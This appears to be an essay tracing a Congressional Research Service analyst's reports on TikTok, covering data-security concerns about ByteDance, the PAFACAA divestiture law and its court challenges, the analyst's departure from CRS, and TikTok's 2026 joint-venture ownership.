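*TikTok* (2023), a CRS Insight numbered IN12131, lists Busch as its only author. It came out two months before the primer on generative AI and six days after the app's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 March 2023 about privacy, national security and children's safety.

TikTok, an app for making and sharing short videos, had more than 150 million users in the United States by its own estimate. Its parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and Busch describes two resulting concerns. Chinese law lets the government compel technology companies operating in China to hand over data, which might include data about Americans. The Chinese government might also influence what Americans see, through TikTok's rules on removing videos and the algorithm that recommends them.

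Chew called allegations that TikTok shared US data with China "emphatically untrue". He pointed to Project Texas, a $1.5 billion plan to keep US data away from the company's operations and employees in China. But Busch cites a 2022 BuzzFeed investigation which found that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly opened nonpublic data about US users. Busch also notes that some researchers thought the threat from TikTok was common to all social media companies.

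The Insight corrects a claim in Chew's written testimony that University of Toronto researchers had found "no overt data transmission by TikTok to the Chinese government". The researchers objected that they had "no visibility into what happened to user data" once it reached TikTok's servers. Their work was therefore evidence against the app sending data directly to the Chinese government, but not against later access to the data on those servers, for example by an employee in China.

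Busch lists four subjects for Congress to consider: a total ban, a forced sale, rules for foreign technology in general, and privacy law. A ban might need new legal authority, conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, or be hard to enforce. A privacy law would also cover TikTok's competitors. Thirteen months later, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless it was sold.

### Working with other analysts

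Busch was one of several people at CRS who wrote about TikTok. Figliola, a specialist in internet and telecommunications policy, wrote a separate technology overview, *TikTok*, dated 30 June 2023.

Busch also contributed to a broader report that August, *Defining and Regulating Online Platforms* (Cho, Zhu and Busch, 2023). Clare Cho, her co-author on the 2022 consumer data report, coordinated it, and Ling Zhu covered telecommunications policy. Federal statutes do not define "online platform", so a bill's definition decides which companies it covers. One question for Congress was whether new competition rules should apply to every platform or only to large ones. The Supreme Court's website has a copy of the report, filed with the web sources for case No. 23-411.

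The largest of these joint projects was *TikTok* (CRS report R48023), a set of frequently asked questions dated 9 April 2024. Busch coordinated it with Michael D. Sutherland, an analyst in international trade and finance, and Peter J. Benson, a legislative attorney.

Analyzing a forced sale of TikTok required all three fields. Whether China would let ByteDance sell its recommendation algorithm depends on Chinese export controls. How TikTok stores data and which companies would have to stop hosting the app are technical questions, and whether Congress may single out a company by name is a constitutional question.

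Eight other people contributed:

- Valerie Brannon, Joanna Lampe and Chris Linebaugh were legislative attorneys.
- Cathleen Cimino-Isaacs, Karen Sutter and Danielle Trachtenberg worked on trade and finance.
- Cho covered industrial organization and business policy, and Zhu telecommunications.

The report doesn't identify who wrote each answer. Judging by job title, Busch probably wrote the passages on data storage and algorithms, but Zhu could have written some of them.

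### The evidence on data and security

ByteDance's nationality was in dispute. The company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and Chew told a Senate committee in January 2024 that it was "a global company and not a Chinese company". Chinese officials have called it a Chinese company and said it must follow China's data and export rules. According to the April Congressional Research Service report, a Beijing subsidiary holds most of the patents on ByteDance's core software.

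In 2021 a firm backed by a Chinese state fund bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a board seat, which went to an official from China's internet regulator. Some experts call such a stake a "golden share" because they think it gives the government far more visibility and influence than a 1 percent stake normally would. ByteDance's ownership is hard to check from outside because the company is private and publishes little about its shareholders.

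TikTok told the House committee in May 2023 that it had never shared US user data with the Chinese government or received a request to do so. This answer covered only TikTok, and as of April 2024 neither TikTok nor ByteDance had disclosed whether ByteDance or its Chinese subsidiaries had received requests. A former ByteDance executive, who was suing the company at the time, alleged that its internal Communist Party committee had access to data about Hong Kong users in 2018. ByteDance denied the allegation.

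The location of the data was also less clear than it had seemed in March 2023, when Busch reported TikTok's statement that all US user data was in the United States and Singapore. In its written answers that May, TikTok acknowledged that data centres in China held at least seven years of data on paid US creators. It stated elsewhere that since July 2022 all new US user data had gone automatically to US servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company.

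Storing data in the United States doesn't prevent someone in Beijing from logging in to access it. To address this, Project Texas was supposed to have a separate US subsidiary control access, while Oracle monitored it and inspected TikTok's source code. By August 2023, press reports described disputes over the code and restrictions that made Oracle's work harder. The Justice Department and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, would not comment on the plan.

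The public evidence was therefore much stronger for access by ByteDance employees in China than for access by the Chinese government. Supporters of restrictions based their case largely on what China could require ByteDance to do in the future, a risk that past conduct can't rule out.

In 2019 the *Guardian* published internal TikTok guidelines for suppressing videos that were politically sensitive to Beijing or showed LGBTQ+ people positively. TikTok later acknowledged that it had also limited the reach of videos showing people who were overweight or had visible disabilities. It said some of these rules had come from ByteDance's wider policies and that local guidelines had since replaced them. The episode showed that the parent company's policies could affect what users saw in other countries, but not that the Chinese government had ordered the suppression. TikTok maintained that it did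 not promote content at any government's request.

Two details in R48023 need checking before being cited. It gives the US audience of musical.ly, the app that ByteDance bought and merged into TikTok, as about 100,000 monthly users. A later CRS briefing gives 80 million, which fits much better with the claim that the purchase helped TikTok grow quickly. The report's summary dates President Biden's withdrawal of an earlier TikTok order to January 2021, while the body gives June.

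### From bill to law

In the earlier order, issued in August 2020, President Trump used emergency economic powers to restrict TikTok. The statute that grants those powers exempts personal communications and informational materials. TikTok and a group of its users argued in separate lawsuits that short videos fell under these exemptions, and both courts temporarily blocked the restrictions. A second Trump order, issued under the CFIUS process, required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US assets, but the two sides put the lawsuit over it on hold while they negotiated. A new statute would let the government act without relying on the emergency powers.

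The House passed such a bill, H.R. 7521, on 13 March 2024. Congress enacted a revised version in April as the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACAA), part of a larger spending law. CRS updated the report quickly, reaching version 6 by 14 May. A marked-up comparison of Sutherland, Busch and Benson's *TikTok* (2024) on the two dates shows the main changes:

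| | 9 April 2024 | 14 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Bill passed by the House | Law in force |
| Time to divest | 180 days | 270 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 |
| Court challenge | Ways in which someone might sue | TikTok and ByteDance's petition of 7 May |
| Project Texas | Near the end, after the constitutional questions | With the questions on data storage |
| Busch's role | Coordinator | Co-coordinator in the closing list |

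PAFACAA bars app stores and internet hosting services from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its owners complete a "qualified divestiture", according to the May edition of the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2024). The law does not directly order ByteDance to sell the app. For a divestiture to qualify, the president must find that a foreign adversary will no longer control the app and that the app will have no operational relationship with any company that an adversary controls.

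An app store or hosting service that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app through it. With a million such users, the maximum would be $5 billion. TikTok could owe up to $500 per affected user if it failed to give people their account data on request before the ban took effect. If TikTok met those requests and the app stores and hosts stopped supporting the app, ByteDance could refuse to sell without owing any penalty.

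The president can extend the deadline only if there is a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress and binding agreements to carry it out. He can also apply the law to other apps with more than a million monthly users if they have certain ties to an adversary country and he finds that they pose a significant security threat.

TikTok and ByteDance argued that PAFACAA violated free speech, punished them without trial, took their property without compensation and denied them equal protection. The April edition had already discussed the first three arguments and cast doubt on the property claim, because courts give national security considerable weight in such cases.

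The federal appeals court in Washington upheld PAFACAA. It rejected the property claim because TikTok could still be sold, so its owners had not lost all its economic value. On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld the law, ruling that it did not violate the companies' First Amendment rights. Three days later, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, according to the February edition of the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025).

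### Leaving CRS

The May 2024 edition is the last dated document in the available record to list Busch as a current CRS analyst. Its front page drops the label "Coordinator" for both Busch and Benson and gives it only to Sutherland. The closing list names Busch and Benson as co-coordinators, so the change doesn't mean that Busch was stepping back.

The next evidence is the 15 October 2024 edition of the survey of science and technology issues. In February, the Congressional Research Service had listed Busch as a contact on six topics. By October, Busch was missing from all of them and from the list of authors:

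- Laurie Harris was again the only contact on artificial intelligence.
- Cho was a contact on Big Tech, social media, consumer privacy and children on the internet, along with several attorneys.
- Blockchain, for which Busch had been the only contact, no longer had its own topic.

The reading lists still included Busch's TikTok Insight and AI primer. But Busch had lost six topics in eight months and gained none, which would be unusual for an analyst who was staying. This suggests a departure but doesn't prove one, because managers can move analysts to other subjects and people take leave.

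In version 11 of R48023, dated 18 February 2025, CRS acknowledges Busch as a "former CRS Analyst" who had co-coordinated and contributed to earlier versions. She had therefore left by that date, and probably by mid-October 2024. If the May listing was up to date, she most likely left between 14 May and 15 October. The author lists in versions 7 to 10, issued between the May and February editions, could narrow this further.

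Cho replaced Busch as a co-coordinator, while Sutherland and Benson kept their roles. Cho already knew the material, since she had contributed to R48023 from the start and had written two earlier reports with Busch. But the coordinators now represented trade, law and economics, with no one from science and technology policy. Zhu, the telecommunications analyst, remained a contributor.

### TikTok in 2026

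President Trump approved a qualified divestiture of TikTok in 2025, and a joint venture with majority US ownership now runs its American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), a briefing updated on 26 August. ByteDance and its affiliates hold 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent stake that PAFACAA uses as one test of foreign adversary control. ByteDance keeps its rights in the recommendation algorithm and is to license a copy to the joint venture. Because of ByteDance's continuing role, some lawmakers question whether China still has influence over the app, and Congress could examine the remaining software and data ties.
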